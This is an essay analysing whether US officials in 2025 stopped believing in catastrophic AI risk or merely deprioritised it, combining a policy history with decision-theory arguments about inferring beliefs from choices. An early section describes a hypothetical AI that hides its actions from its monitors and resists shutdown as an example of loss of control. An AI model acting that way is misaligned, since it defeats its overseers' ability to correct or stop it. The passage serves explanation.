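# Did officials stop believing in catastrophic AI risk in 2025, or rank it lower?

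## What changed in official statements on AI risk in 2025?

Catastrophic AI risk is the chance that advanced artificial intelligence causes or enables harm on the scale of mass death, the collapse of vital systems or the loss of human control. The term does not cover fake videos, biased hiring software or lost jobs, though some of these harms are serious. In November 2023 the United States, 27 other countries and the European Union warned in a joint statement of catastrophic harm from the most capable AI systems. By the summer of 2025 the senior American officials in charge of AI talked mainly about opportunity and competition with China, and they tended to treat safety as an obstacle when it came up.

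Officials may have thought catastrophe unlikely, or thought it possible and put other goals first. Either view could lead to a speech about growth that leaves out the danger, so it is hard to tell from public statements which one they held.

### Misuse and loss of control

Misuse risk is the risk of harm by people who use AI as a tool. In the usual example, someone with a grudge and little laboratory training asks a chatbot how to obtain a pathogen, how to grow it and why the last batch failed. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which OpenAI's o3 model beat 94% of domain experts at troubleshooting virology lab protocols. The report also stresses how much is still unknown. A would-be attacker still needs equipment, regulated materials and the skill to carry out difficult procedures, and researchers who tried to test whether AI helps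 people make real biological weapons could breach the Biological Weapons Convention. Even so, several developers added safeguards to new models in 2025 because they could not rule out that the models would help a novice build a biological weapon.

Loss-of-control risk is the risk that AI systems cause harm by acting against the intentions of those responsible for them, even if nobody wants the damage. For example, a system that runs a large computer network might pursue a goal it picked up in training that its developers never intended, and to achieve it, hide its actions from the people who monitor it and resist shutdown. In severe cases, regaining control is ruinously expensive or impossible. Bengio and colleagues write that for this to happen, AI systems must be capable enough to undermine oversight, tend to use that capability to do so, and be deployed in a way that gives them the opportunity.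 In February 2026 they judged that the systems they had reviewed showed early signs of the relevant capabilities but fell short of the necessary level.

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of the views of 272 experts, lists plain system failure as another route to mass harm, besides misuse and loss of control. But most of the political argument has been about those two, and experts disagree widely about loss of control. According to Bengio and colleagues, some experts consider a catastrophic loss of control implausible, while others think it could plausibly result in human extinction. An official who gives loss of control a very low chance therefore agrees with some experts, and the low estimate is not a sign of bad faith.

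### From Bletchley to the AI Action Plan

Britain hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. The countries present, including China and the United States, agreed on a text that the UK Government published as *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023). For frontier models, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models of the time, the governments expected substantial risks from "potential intentional misuse or unintended issues of control" and saw a "potential for serious, even catastrophic, harm".

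Two days before the summit, President Joe Biden had signed *Executive Order 14110* (2023), an instruction to federal agencies that the next president could cancel with a signature. The order defined a class of powerful models by the dangers they might pose, such as making it much easier for non-experts to build chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, enabling powerful cyberattacks, or evading human control "through means of deception or obfuscation". Companies developing such models had to give the government their training plans, security measures and safety test results. Until the Commerce Department settled the technical details, this duty applied to any model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, or more than 10²³ if it learned mainly from biological sequences. In the same year, the Biden administration set up the AI Safety Institute, a testing body inside the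 Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology.

The order also covered fraud, discrimination, workers' rights, privacy and many other subjects, so a critic could want it revoked without having read the paragraphs on pathogens.

The people in charge changed on 20 January 2025, when Donald Trump returned as president with JD Vance as his vice president. David Sacks, a venture capitalist and former PayPal executive, became special advisor for AI and crypto, a new White House post usually called AI and crypto "czar". Trump had picked him in December 2024 (McKenzie, 2024, *Tech VC to be Trump's PCAST Chair, AI and Crypto 'Czar'*). Howard Lutnick became Secretary of Commerce, which put him in charge of the AI Safety Institute. Michael Kratsios, the country's chief technology officer in Trump's first term, became director of the White House Office of Science and Technology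 Policy after the Senate confirmed him in March.

Sacks stepped down from his post in March 2026, Reuters reported, and moved to the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, which he now co-chairs with Kratsios. His departure does not appear to reflect a change of policy. Mitchell (2026), in *David Sacks Out as AI and Crypto Czar*, reports that he had used up the 130 days of service allowed to a special government employee.

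Trump revoked Biden's AI order on his first day. It is the 59th of 78 entries in the White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025). The reasons Trump gave there concern diversity programs, the border and climate policy, and he offered no view on AI risk. Three days later he signed the White House's *Executive Order 14179* (2025), which made it national policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". He gave his advisers on science, AI and national security 180 days to write a plan for that, and told them to find anything agencies had done under Biden's order that stood in the way. These orders show what Trump wanted from AI policy, but they reveal little about how likely he thought a catastrophe was.

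In February, at the Paris summit, the third in the series that began at Bletchley, Vance dismissed "hand-wringing about safety", a line Platformer recalled a year later in *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment*. The change of vocabulary was not purely American, because the organizers had already dropped "safety" from the summit's title. Bletchley was an AI Safety Summit, Paris was an AI Action Summit, and India followed with an AI Impact Summit in 2026.

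On 3 June 2025, the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) announced that the AI Safety Institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), with a focus on "demonstrable risks". Observers disagreed about how much this changed. Carvao (2025) saw a pivot from long-term risk mitigation toward speed and competitiveness. *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, MacKenzie's post for an advocacy group, included a statement welcoming the continuation of the institute's core mission under a new name. Both interpretations concern what the institute would do and don't establish how likely Lutnick thought a disaster was.

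On 23 July 2025, the White House released the AI Action Plan, a strategy Trump had ordered. It recommends more than 90 federal actions and has three parts, on innovation, infrastructure, and international diplomacy and security. According to the House Science Committee's *Advancing America's AI Action Plan* (2026), a briefing for a hearing with Kratsios, his office led the work and drew on more than 10,000 public comments. Despite its language about a race, the plan kept a number of safety provisions.

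### Five explanations

A person's risk estimate is how likely they think a stated harm is, apart from how much they care about it or what they would give up to prevent it. The distinction matters here because "I'm not worried about that" can mean either that the speaker thinks the harm is unlikely or that they don't care much about it.

Saying that officials stopped believing in catastrophic AI risk means that the same people now think it is less likely than they did before. Such an official could sincerely say, "Two years ago an AI disaster looked like a real possibility to me, but I've watched the models since then and I no longer expect one."

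Officials ranked catastrophic AI risk lower, or deprioritized it, if they still think it as likely as before but now put other goals, such as growth or competition with China, ahead of reducing it. Such an official might accept the risk to keep China from developing advanced AI first.

Officials can only have stopped believing in catastrophic AI risk if they believed in it before. Someone who never thought a catastrophe likely has a low estimate of the risk but hasn't lowered it.

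Three other explanations are easy to confuse with these. One is selective belief, or taking some catastrophic AI risks seriously while dismissing others. The likely split is between misuse and loss of control. An official might fear that an AI virology tutor could help a terrorist, but dismiss a computer that refuses to be switched off as a movie plot. Observers who hear only the dismissal could wrongly conclude that he has stopped believing in catastrophic risk altogether, while those who see only his biosecurity budget could wrongly conclude that he believes in all of it and has gone quiet for political reasons.

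Officials may also reasonably doubt that the proposed safety measures work. An official might believe the danger is real but think that making companies send their test results to Washington won't stop it. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" for governments, in which waiting for proof leaves society exposed, while acting too early can entrench measures that don't work. According to Platformer, Vance and Sacks have suggested that AI companies asking for regulation may be trying to shut out competitors. People who suspect this often also claim that the companies exaggerate the danger, but a company can lobby for a self-serving rule against a real threat.

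Finally, the election may have replaced officials who took catastrophic risk seriously with others who had always thought it overblown. Trump, Vance, Sacks, Kratsios and Lutnick all came from outside the administration that signed the Bletchley text. At a lower level, Elizabeth Kelly, the first director of the AI Safety Institute, stepped down shortly after Trump's inauguration, as Goldman (2026) notes in *Trump's AI policy team came into office opposing everything Biden did*. Turnover of this kind can reverse what a government says about a risk even if no individual's estimate of it changes.

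These explanations can overlap. One official could regard loss of control as fantasy, take bioweapons seriously, think Biden's reporting rule useless, and consider China a higher priority than any of these issues. Officials in the same administration, such as Vance and Lutnick, may also have different reasons for their positions.

### What would change their minds

The reason to care which explanation is right is that they predict different reactions to the same news.

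Two officials could oppose mandatory testing of new models for different reasons. In this example, with invented numbers, the first puts the chance of an AI-assisted pandemic in the next decade at 1 in 10,000. The second puts it at 1 in 50 but thinks losing the AI race to China would be worse. Suppose a careful experiment shows that novices with a chatbot can do the hard laboratory steps that novices without one cannot. The first official should then change their view a lot, because an important assumption was wrong. The second had more or less assumed this already and has much less reason to change. If the news is instead that Chinese developers have fallen years behind, the second official should reconsider, because losing the race has become a less urgent concern. This news gives the first official no similar reason to reconsider, because they never dismissed a pandemic on account of the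 race.

The best way to persuade officials also depends on why their statements changed. If they think the risk is low, published test results are the right evidence. If they accept the risk but rank it lower, it makes more sense to look for precautions that cause little delay, or for an agreement that also binds competitors. An official who accepts some dangers but dismisses others needs evidence about the ones he dismisses, and more studies of pathogens will not change his view of rogue AI. An official who doubts that the proposed measures work needs to see one work. If the statements changed because new officials replaced the old ones, the next appointments may matter more than any argument.

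Some events change both the evidence of danger and the goals that compete with it, and a strong enough shock should move almost everyone. In the spring of 2026, Anthropic's Mythos model proved so good at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities that the White House began to consider government review of new models before release. Platformer concluded that officials had discovered the safety concerns were right all along. But Goldman found that the renewed interest in testing was framed around immediate national security rather than existential danger, and national security had been among the administration's stated goals since Trump's order of January 2025. An official who had always believed in the danger but ranked it below other goals would also have had good reason to act.

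## Can a policy choice reveal how likely its maker thinks a catastrophe is?

An outsider can't tell from a policy choice alone how likely an official thinks a catastrophe is, because different combinations of beliefs and values can lead to the same choice. Economists call this the identification problem. Choices are still usually better evidence of belief than speeches, because a choice requires giving something up.

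### A decision rule with invented numbers

Suppose officials adopt a safety measure whenever

p × r × L > C

p is the probability the official gives to a catastrophe, r is the share of that probability the measure would remove, L is the loss if the catastrophe happens, and C is the total downside of the measure, including any advantage lost to a rival. L and C measure how much the official minds each outcome, so two people can assign different values of L to the same disaster. Officials don't actually do this multiplication, but anyone who weighs a danger against the downsides of reducing it does something like it, and the rule makes it easier to see how much an outsider can infer from the decision.

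The numbers from here on are invented. Let L, the loss from a catastrophe, be 1,000. The measure requires AI companies to send their safety test results to the government, and it removes 10% of the risk. An official in the old administration puts the chance of a catastrophe at 2% and the cost of the measure at 1. Her expected benefit is 0.02 × 0.1 × 1,000 = 2, which exceeds 1, so she adopts it.

After an election, two new officials consider the same duty. Official A agrees with his predecessor that the duty costs 1, but he puts the chance of a catastrophe at 0.4% instead of 2%. He expects a benefit of only 0.4, so he repeals the duty. Official B agrees with the predecessor that the chance is 2%, so he expects a benefit of 2. But he thinks the paperwork will help China catch up, and he counts that as an additional cost of 2. The total cost of 3 exceeds the benefit, so he repeals the duty too.

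A and B both sign the repeal, A because of a low estimate of the risk and B because he ranks the risk below the race despite a high estimate. An observer can't tell these reasons apart from the signatures alone. If the observer assumes that B weighs the tradeoff as his predecessor did, they will conclude that B puts the chance of catastrophe below 1%, where the benefit falls below 1, when his actual estimate is 2%.

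Suppose a cheaper measure, perhaps a voluntary testing agreement, works equally well and costs 0.2. A gets a benefit of 0.4 from it and B gets 2, so both keep it. Someone who thought the chance of catastrophe was 0.01% would get a benefit of 0.01 and drop it. An official who keeps the agreement must therefore put the chance above 0.2%, the point at which benefit and cost are equal. This rules out near-total disbelief, but it doesn't distinguish A from B, because both put the chance above 0.2%. The safety provisions kept in the AI Action Plan are evidence of this kind to the extent that they cost the administration little.

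We would learn more from an official who dropped such a cheap measure. On these numbers, he would have to think the chance of catastrophe was below 0.2%, so he could not be A or B.

| Official | p | Benefit (p × r × L) | Cost C | Reporting duty | Agreement costing 0.2 | Duty, if the race cost disappears | Duty, if p rises fivefold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predecessor | 2% | 2 | 1 | adopts | keeps | adopts | adopts |
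| A | 0.4% | 0.4 | 1 | repeals | keeps | declines | adopts |
| B | 2% | 2 | 3 | repeals | keeps | adopts | adopts |
| Near-disbeliever | 0.01% | 0.01 | 1 | repeals | drops | declines | declines |

The floor depends on the assumptions used to calculate it. If the official minds a catastrophe ten times as much, so that L is 10,000, the floor falls from 0.2% to 0.02%. If the agreement also helps to catch ordinary criminals, that benefit alone may be worth 0.2 to him, and keeping the agreement then sets no floor on his estimate. A measure that survives because nobody has reviewed it sets no floor either.

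### How to tell A from B

The cleanest test is to remove the cost that only B counts. Suppose China imposes the same duty on its own companies. B's cost falls from 3 to 1, below his benefit of 2, so he adopts the duty. A's benefit of 0.4 is still below his cost of 1, so he declines. An outsider who saw this would have good reason to think the race had been holding B back and something else was holding A back.

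History may not provide that experiment, but an outsider can also look for measures unrelated to the race. If one of them works as well as the duty and imposes a burden of 0.5, B will adopt it and A won't. The burden must be between 0.4 and 2 to distinguish them, since both would adopt a measure below that range and reject one above it. But the outsider doesn't know those limits, because they depend on the estimates he is trying to discover.

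Frightening news is a much less reliable test. Suppose a new model makes everyone think a catastrophe is five times as likely. A's estimate rises to 2% and his benefit to 2, above his cost of 1. B's estimate rises to 10% and his benefit to 10, above his cost of 3. Both adopt the duty, so when policy changes generally after a big shock, like the one in 2026, an outsider may not be able to tell what anyone believed beforehand.

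A smaller shock could lead A and B to different choices. If their estimates only double, A's benefit of 0.8 is still too small, while B's benefit of 4 is enough. But the official who reacts to a smaller shock doesn't necessarily have the higher estimate. If A started at 0.8% instead of 0.4%, his estimate would still be lower than B's, but he would change his mind after a rise of just over 25%, whereas B would need more than 50%.

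News that AI is more dangerous is often also news that it is more powerful, which makes losing a race over it worse. Suppose B's race cost rises in step with his estimate. After the fivefold shock his benefit is 10, but his cost is 1 plus 10, so he still says no. A now says yes, so an observer would probably take A for the believer and B for the skeptic, even though B thinks catastrophe is more likely than A does.

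The choice also depends on the other terms in the rule. Someone who agrees that the chance is 2% but thinks the reporting duty removes only 2% of the risk would calculate a benefit of 0.02 × 0.02 × 1,000 = 0.4, the same as A's. He would adopt the duty if someone convinced him that it removed 10%.

The last official is D, since C already stands for the cost. D thinks a catastrophe has a 2% chance but minds it less than the others do, perhaps because he gives little weight to people who aren't born yet. His L is 200. He also gets a benefit of 0.4 from the duty. The outsider can't tell D from A by their choices, because p times L is 4 for both. They will make the same choice about any measure, whatever its cost or its effect on the risk. Removing the race cost doesn't help the outsider tell them apart either.

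### Savage's bets and where they fail

The trouble with A and D is an instance of a general result in decision theory, which began with an attempt to show the opposite. In 1954 the American statistician Leonard Savage argued that an observer can infer a person's probabilities from her choices. If she can choose between a bet that pays $100 if it rains tomorrow and one that pays $100 if it doesn't, and she prefers the bet on rain, she presumably thinks rain is more likely. To get a number, the observer can offer her a choice between the bet on rain and one that pays $100 if a ball drawn at random from an urn is red, where 30 of the urn's 100 balls are red. If she has no preference, she thinks the chance of rain is 30%.

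Savage's construction was more general and needed no urn. He began with states of the world (rain, no rain), consequences (the money) and acts, which assign a consequence to each state. He then set conditions on a person's preferences among acts. Two of these are that a better prize should remain better whichever event occurs, and that the size of the prize shouldn't affect which event she would rather bet on. Baccelli (2015) explains in *Do bets reveal beliefs?* that if her preferences meet all the conditions, she can be represented as maximizing expected utility, which is the sum of each consequence's value weighted by the probability of the state in which she gets it. Savage claimed that only one set of probabilities would fit. These probabilities are inferred from the same choices as the utilities, or "jointly", as Karni and Schmeidler (1980) put it in *An Expected Utility Theory for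 State-Dependent Preferences*.

The probability is unique only if $100 is worth the same to her whether or not it rains. That assumption is harmless for rain, but the economist Robert Aumann wrote to Savage about a case in which it fails. Mr. Smith's wife is about to have an operation that will either cure her or kill her. Someone wants to learn from his bets how likely he thinks she is to survive, but money won't be worth the same to him if she dies.

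Baccelli considers several ways Mr. Smith might react to his wife's death, each time fixing Mr. Smith's true belief in advance to see whether the method can recover it. In one version, Mr. Smith thinks the odds are even, but each dollar would be worth half as much to him as a widower. His bets meet all of Savage's conditions, yet he bets as though her survival were twice as likely as her death, so the method puts her chance of survival at two-thirds. In another version, he also thinks the odds are even, but he would be too devastated by her death for any amount of money to matter to him. He won't give up a cent for a bet on her death, so the method assigns it a probability of zero. In a third version, he would become more cautious with money if she died. His preferred bet changes with the size of the prize, so the method can't rank the two outcomes by likelihood.

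Decision theorists call this state-dependent utility, meaning that the value of a consequence depends on the state of the world in which it occurs. According to *A parsimonious theory of evidence-based choice* (2016), the economist Jacques Drèze in 1961, and later Aumann, pointed out that Savage's probabilities are unique only under the assumption that utility is the same in every state. Savage granted that the problem was serious but told Aumann he was "willing to live with it until something better comes along".

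An example in Tsakas (2023), *Belief identification by proxy*, shows how large the error can be when we infer a belief from a choice. A man is paralyzed by Guillain-Barré syndrome, and his wife can pay $10,000 for an insurance policy that pays $100,000 if he doesn't recover. She is indifferent to buying it. If a dollar is worth the same to her whether or not he recovers, she must think there is a 10% chance that he stays paralyzed, because a 90% chance of losing $10,000 balances a 10% chance of gaining $90,000. But if money would be worth three times as much to her with a healthy husband to share it with, the same indifference implies a 25% chance, and if it would be worth nine times as much, a 50% chance.

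Observing more bets of the same kind won't narrow this down. The probabilities can be replaced with any others that leave no state at zero, as long as the utilities in each state are multiplied by the old probability divided by the new one. Every expected utility then stays the same, and so does every choice. Applying this change to Official A gives Official D, whose p is five times as large and whose L is a fifth of the size.

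Even when a person's preferences look well behaved, it isn't safe to assume that a payoff has the same value to her in every case. The statisticians Mark Schervish, Teddy Seidenfeld and Joseph Kadane were among those who discussed why in 1990. Suppose that next year a dollar will buy either 100 yen or 150 yen, and that a trader doesn't care in which of the two cases she receives a dollar. An observer who assumes that dollars have a constant value to her will conclude that she thinks the cases equally likely. An observer who assumes that yen have a constant value to her will conclude that she gives the first case a 60% probability, because she treats 100 yen in that case as equal to 150 yen in the other. Her choices give no reason to prefer either assumption.

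Baccelli concludes that if a person's choices show she cares what she gets in some event, they establish only that she gives that event a probability above zero, unless we make further assumptions. The floor of 0.2% under A and B therefore depended on the assumption that L was 1,000. Without a number for L, the official who keeps the cheap agreement has shown only that he thinks a catastrophe is possible.

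Cases like the devastated Mr. Smith's are common when the event is a catastrophe. Nobody can collect on a bet that humanity will die out, so even someone who thinks extinction quite likely has no reason to pay anything for one. A market price near zero for such a bet would therefore not be evidence that extinction is unlikely.

A policy choice also differs from a bet on rain because an official who adopts a safety measure is trying to make the catastrophe less likely. In *Expected Utility in 3D*, Baccelli (2021) retells Drèze's example of an archer who is offered $100 if he misses the target. The archer will eagerly take the bet because he can miss on purpose, so his eagerness shows nothing about his aim. Baccelli calls this act-dependence and counts it as a separate reason why the standard theory doesn't give a proper behavioral measure of probability. In the decision rule it appears as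 r, the official's opinion of whether the measure works.

Some theorists have replied that none of this matters, because if two sets of probabilities and utilities predict the same choices, an economist can use whichever is more convenient. That is reasonable for someone who only wants to predict bets, but Tsakas (2022), in *Belief identification with state-dependent utilities*, points out that people often want to know the belief itself. For example, an investor who asks a real estate expert about future house prices is deciding what to buy herself and doesn't much care what the expert will buy.

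The case of officials is similar, and it has practical consequences. Suppose a convincing report persuades both A and D that the chance of catastrophe is 4%. A's benefit rises from 0.4 to 4 and he adopts the reporting duty, while D's rises from 0.4 to 0.8 and he doesn't. Until then they had made all the same choices, so only someone who knew their beliefs could have predicted that they would respond differently to the report.

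### Can better questions solve the problem?

All the progress since Savage's letter has required more than observing people's ordinary choices. *On State Dependent Preferences and Subjective Probabilities* (Schmeidler, Karni and Vind, 1983) adds the preferences a person would have under a hypothetical probability. The idea is that if you tell Mr. Smith to suppose the operation has an 80% chance of success, his answers no longer depend on his own guess, so they show how much he values money with his wife alive and with his wife dead. You can then remove the effect of those values from his real bets to find his belief.

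*On the determination of subjective probability by choices* (2000) reports that this system rests on an arbitrary auxiliary probability and so doesn't guarantee a unique answer, while a related system by Karni and Schmeidler does. Baccelli has a more basic reservation about the related system, which is that it requires Mr. Smith to say whether he would rather have one prospect while believing the odds to be 80% or another while believing them to be 30%. Nobody ever faces such a choice, because people choose with the beliefs they have. Baccelli thinks any full solution must go beyond choices in some such way. It would be worth asking an official, "If you knew the chance was 2%, would you accept the reporting duty?", but the answer would be testimony rather than a policy choice.

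Tsakas (2025), in the published version of *Belief identification by proxy*, tries to keep using real bets by placing them on something other than the event in question. The paralyzed man enters a drug trial in which he has an even chance of getting the drug or a placebo, and his wife doesn't know which. She cares enormously whether he recovers, but given either outcome, she has no reason to care which pill he took. So an observer can offer her one set of bets on the pill that counts only if he recovers and another that counts only if he doesn't. Neither set requires her to compare the value of money across the two outcomes.

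Suppose, with invented numbers, her bets show that she thinks there's an 80% chance he had the drug if he recovers, and a 40% chance if he doesn't. Her overall probability that he had the drug must be 50%, because she knows the trial is a coin toss. That is only possible if she thinks he has a 25% chance of recovering. She therefore thinks the chance that he gets the placebo and recovers is 0.25 × 0.2 = 5%. Since he gets the placebo half the time, she must think his chance of recovering on it is 10%. That is also her estimate of his chance of recovering if there had been no trial.

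Tsakas suggests that where there's no drug trial, evidence of doubtful quality can take its place. The wife hears a doctor's prediction, knowing there's a 50% chance that the doctor is a charlatan. The equivalent for AI could be a laboratory test that shows a model to be dangerous, with a known chance that the test was worthless. But the official would have to bet on the quality of the test. Some of the bets would pay only if there were a catastrophe, and money would still need to have some value to the official then. A cabinet secretary probably wouldn't agree to this.

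### Belief and desire come as a pair

The American philosopher Donald Davidson held that a choice between actions generally depends on both how we value their possible consequences and how likely we think those consequences are. A man who leaves his umbrella at home may expect sunshine, or he may expect rain and not mind getting wet. We can't tell what he expects without some idea of what he minds, or the reverse, so we have to interpret his beliefs and desires together.

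Davidson asked how someone who knew nothing of a person's language or mind could work out what the person believed, wanted and meant. Belief and meaning are hard to separate in that problem, much as belief and desire are here. *One Hundred Years of Donald Davidson*, by Amoretti, De Caro and Ervas, describes his solution as "holding one factor steady" to work out the other. Removing B's race-related reason against the duty is a test of that sort, because his estimate of the risk stays the same.

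Davidson also relied on a principle of charity, under which an interpreter assumes that most of what the other person believes is true. This works well for sentences about the weather, but it helps little in working out what an official believes about catastrophic AI risk. Experts disagree widely about that risk, so a charitable interpreter could attribute almost any of their estimates to the official.

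In *Radical Interpretation and Decision Theory*, Hattiangadi and Stefánsson examine Richard Jeffrey's decision theory, which Davidson and the philosopher David Lewis relied on. They imagine an interpreter who knows every choice that a woman named Karla is disposed to make. Karla presumably has a view on whether it is more likely that it will snow in London and she will have a successful career, or that it will snow in Copenhagen and she will have a successful career. But her preferences fix only the products of probability and utility, so two interpretations can disagree about which is more likely and still both fit every choice she would make.

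Some theories do better, but Hattiangadi and Stefánsson find that they either demand more consistency than real people have or require information that the interpreter could not get from behavior. Their target is a philosophical thesis about whether physical facts determine what people think, and an outsider studying officials has advantages that their interpreter lacks, such as speaking the officials' language.

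Davidson thought that some remaining indeterminacy was harmless, like the choice between Fahrenheit and Celsius. I don't think the comparison works for A and D. The two scales describe the same temperature, but an official who thinks the chance is 0.4% and one who thinks it is 2% disagree about the world, and the first has more to learn from the report that says 4%.

### Would more choices settle it?

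The natural reply is that an official makes hundreds of choices over a career and explains many of them, so the odd combinations of belief and value that fit one choice won't fit them all.

A's choices already put bounds on his estimate. He keeps a measure that costs 0.2 and repeals an equally effective one that costs 1, so if L is 1,000, he must put the chance between 0.2% and 1%. His choices on a few more measures with costs in between would narrow the range. Choices about other dangers can help estimate L. Suppose everyone agrees that some natural pandemic has a 1% chance of happening, and that a program would remove the danger entirely. If A would pay up to 10 for the program and D would pay no more than 2, dividing by 1% gives an L of 1,000 for A and 200 for D, and the outsider can tell them apart. This carries over to AI only if each of them minds an AI catastrophe as much as he minds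 the pandemic, but that seems a more reasonable assumption than any particular number for L.

An official can believe in one catastrophic AI risk and not another, so his choices about pathogens won't narrow down how likely he thinks loss of control is. That would require evidence of how he acts on measures that help only against loss of control.

Observing more decisions doesn't by itself reveal how likely an official thinks a catastrophe is. Each new measure gives an outsider one more inequality, but it also adds two unknowns, the official's estimates of the measure's effect (r) and its cost (C). Ten decisions give ten inequalities and 22 unknowns: ten r's, ten C's, the probability of catastrophe (p) and the loss it would cause (L). The outsider has to get the costs and effects from other sources, such as budgets, lobbying records, technical studies or the official's own account.

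Some statistical methods can estimate a person's beliefs without knowing their values, by using repeated choices the person makes as different evidence comes in. Tsakas notes that these methods don't work for one-shot events, such as a particular husband's recovery or the next presidential election. A global catastrophe is also a one-shot event, and an administration revokes its predecessor's executive order only once.

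The decisions of 2025 are also unusually coarse evidence of what officials believed. Trump revoked Biden's AI order as a whole, so an official could have a C for the entire package without ever having formed one for the reporting duty. Governments also make decisions collectively. If A and B sit on the same committee and both vote for repeal, there is no single estimate behind the committee's decision, and an observer who tried to compute one might well get a number that neither of them holds.

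The remaining evidence is what officials say. Baccelli notes that one can always ask people what they believe, and that economists prefer bets partly because they want the beliefs on which a person is prepared to act. But speech can supply what the choices leave out. If B says that the reporting duty would hand China the lead, an outsider learns that his C includes the harm of losing the race, and his repeal no longer suggests a low estimate. But A can say the same thing, because he may find it easier to defend repeal as a way to beat China than to tell worried scientists that he thinks they're wrong.

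## Had these officials ever thought the risk was high?

Trump, Vance and Sacks all talked about dangers from AI before January 2025, but their statements don't show that any of them once thought a catastrophe was likely and later changed his mind. The US government's tone changed mostly because different people were speaking for it.

### Trump

In February 2024, while running for president, Trump told Fox Business that AI was "maybe the most dangerous thing out there". According to The Washington Times (2024), he had just called a central bank digital currency "very dangerous" too, so his wording is weak evidence that he thought the risk was high. He was bothered by a fake video in which he appeared to endorse a product. According to CoinDesk (2024), he said that "something has to be done about this" quickly, because such fakes could be used in wars.

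Four months later, Trump described how a fake video, which isn't a catastrophic risk in itself, could lead to a catastrophe. On the influencer Logan Paul's podcast, he imagined a fake video of the American president announcing that thirteen nuclear missiles were on their way, and a rival leader striking first because he couldn't tell it was false. TIME's *Trump Worries AI Deepfakes Could Trigger Nuclear War* reports that Trump had asked Elon Musk whether the leader would have any way of knowing, and that Musk had said no.

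A nuclear war started by a fake would be a catastrophic misuse of AI, so Trump had at least one such risk in mind in 2024. He didn't say how likely he thought it was. Spectrum News 13 (2024) summed up his worries in the interview as "mostly deepfakes", and TIME doesn't mention AI systems escaping human control.

In the same conversation he said "We have to take the lead over China" and complained that environmentalists' objections to energy use could hold America back, so he was already thinking about the race when he told the story about the missiles. His January 2025 order made American dominance the goal, and that September he told the UN General Assembly that AI could be one of the great things ever but could also be dangerous. He may have seen some danger throughout and always ranked it below the race, or he may have been shaken by a fake of himself and later thought about the danger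 less. Both fit the record, which doesn't show that he lowered his estimate of the risk.

### Vance

On 11 July 2024, four days before Trump picked him as his running mate, Vance spoke at a Senate Commerce Committee hearing on privacy and AI. *Senate Hearing 118-732* records him acknowledging "a number of issues I worry about". He gave the example of more believable chatbots, which could help predators prey on children online.

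Vance then told Morgan Reed, who represented a trade association of app developers, that he also worried about the heads of large technology companies who kept coming to Congress to talk about AI's terrible dangers and ask for quick regulation. He suspected that rules written under that pressure would protect companies already ahead in AI at the expense of newcomers and consumers. Also while he was a senator, GZERO Media reported that he had called the companies' focus on existential risk a lobbying tactic.

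In Paris in February 2025, Vance warned against "excessive regulation" (Fortune, 2025) and suggested that big companies asking for safety rules might be doing so for their own benefit. He had made the same argument seven months earlier, in a different job and to a different audience, which is good evidence that his views on regulation and the companies' motives had not changed.

It is weaker evidence about Vance's estimate of the risk, since a self-serving rule can still address a real threat. He named no catastrophe in July 2024, but that doesn't mean much because the hearing was about privacy and he had only a few minutes. Still, these remarks don't show that he ever believed in catastrophic AI risk.

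### Sacks and Kratsios

Sacks had talked about AI for years on *All-In*, the podcast he hosts with three other investors. In April 2023 they discussed ChaosGPT, a program that someone had given the goal of destroying humanity, largely as a joke. Sacks's co-host Chamath Palihapitiya wanted a new agency, similar to the one that approves drugs, to test powerful models in a closed environment before release. He thought a model might otherwise help someone without technical skill bring down a plane.

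Sacks thought this was premature. He said the others were imagining an AI more powerful than any that existed, although he believed AI would become that powerful. He also doubted that an agency could do the job. Drug regulators have double-blind trials, but nobody had agreed on a test for whether software was safe. He expected approvals to go to people with political connections, while a student with a project in a dorm room wouldn't know how to get one.

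In 2023, Sacks thought the immediate danger was low, took the later danger more seriously and didn't think the proposed remedy would work. Before he joined the government, he also wrote on X that he found OpenAI's stated mission unsettling because artificial general intelligence, a system that could match people at most mental work, was "a potential successor species". Of the four men's earlier statements, this one comes closest to expressing worry about catastrophic risk, and it concerns loss of control.

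By August 2025 Sacks was arguing against the "doomer" narrative (Lichtenberg 2025, *Trump's AI czar plants flag in 'doomer' debate*), and in November he blamed public distrust of AI on a "Doomer Industrial Complex" (Roytburg 2025). He is therefore the official most likely to have lowered his estimate of the risk. But he had never said how likely he thought the successor species was, and he could say that the doomers had been wrong without having agreed with them. On a podcast episode from late May 2025 the hosts still granted that existential risk from AI was real, though it isn't clear which of them was speaking each time. Sacks changed most clearly in how he talked about the people who warn of the danger. In 2023 he told a worried friend that it was too early to regulate, but by late 2025 he was describing such people as part of a plot.

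Kratsios's earlier view of the risk is less clear. As chief technology officer in Trump's first term, he promoted the White House's AI principles of January 2020, which directed agencies to consider safety and avoid needless regulation. In September 2025 he told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected centralized international control of AI. Both positions favor limited regulation, but neither shows how likely he thought a catastrophe was, and the principles came out almost three years before ChatGPT. They therefore can't establish whether his estimate changed.

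### New people in the same jobs

Reason's *Kelsey Piper* (2025) points out that Vance took nearly the opposite position in Paris to the one his predecessor, Kamala Harris, had taken in Britain in November 2023. The vice president's emphasis shifted from safety to opportunity in 15 months, but a different person held the office, and Vance had said something similar to his Paris remarks as a senator.

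A government's average estimate of the risk can fall a long way when its officials are replaced. Suppose five outgoing officials each put the chance of a catastrophe at 2%, and their five successors each put it at 0.4%. The average drops by four-fifths on inauguration day, though none of the ten has changed their mind. In general, the average can change because the officials who stay revise their estimates, because the new officials' estimates differ from those of the officials who left, or both. None of the most senior American officials stayed, so all of the change at that level that day came from replacing them.

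The newcomers could have changed their minds before they took office, so their earlier statements matter. The timing of the policy also makes it less likely that they adopted it after studying new evidence in office. By July 2024, the Republican platform already promised to repeal Biden's AI order, and Vance was known for opposing AI regulation, according to 404 Media's *AI Maxers Thrilled with Trump’s Vice President Pick JD Vance*.

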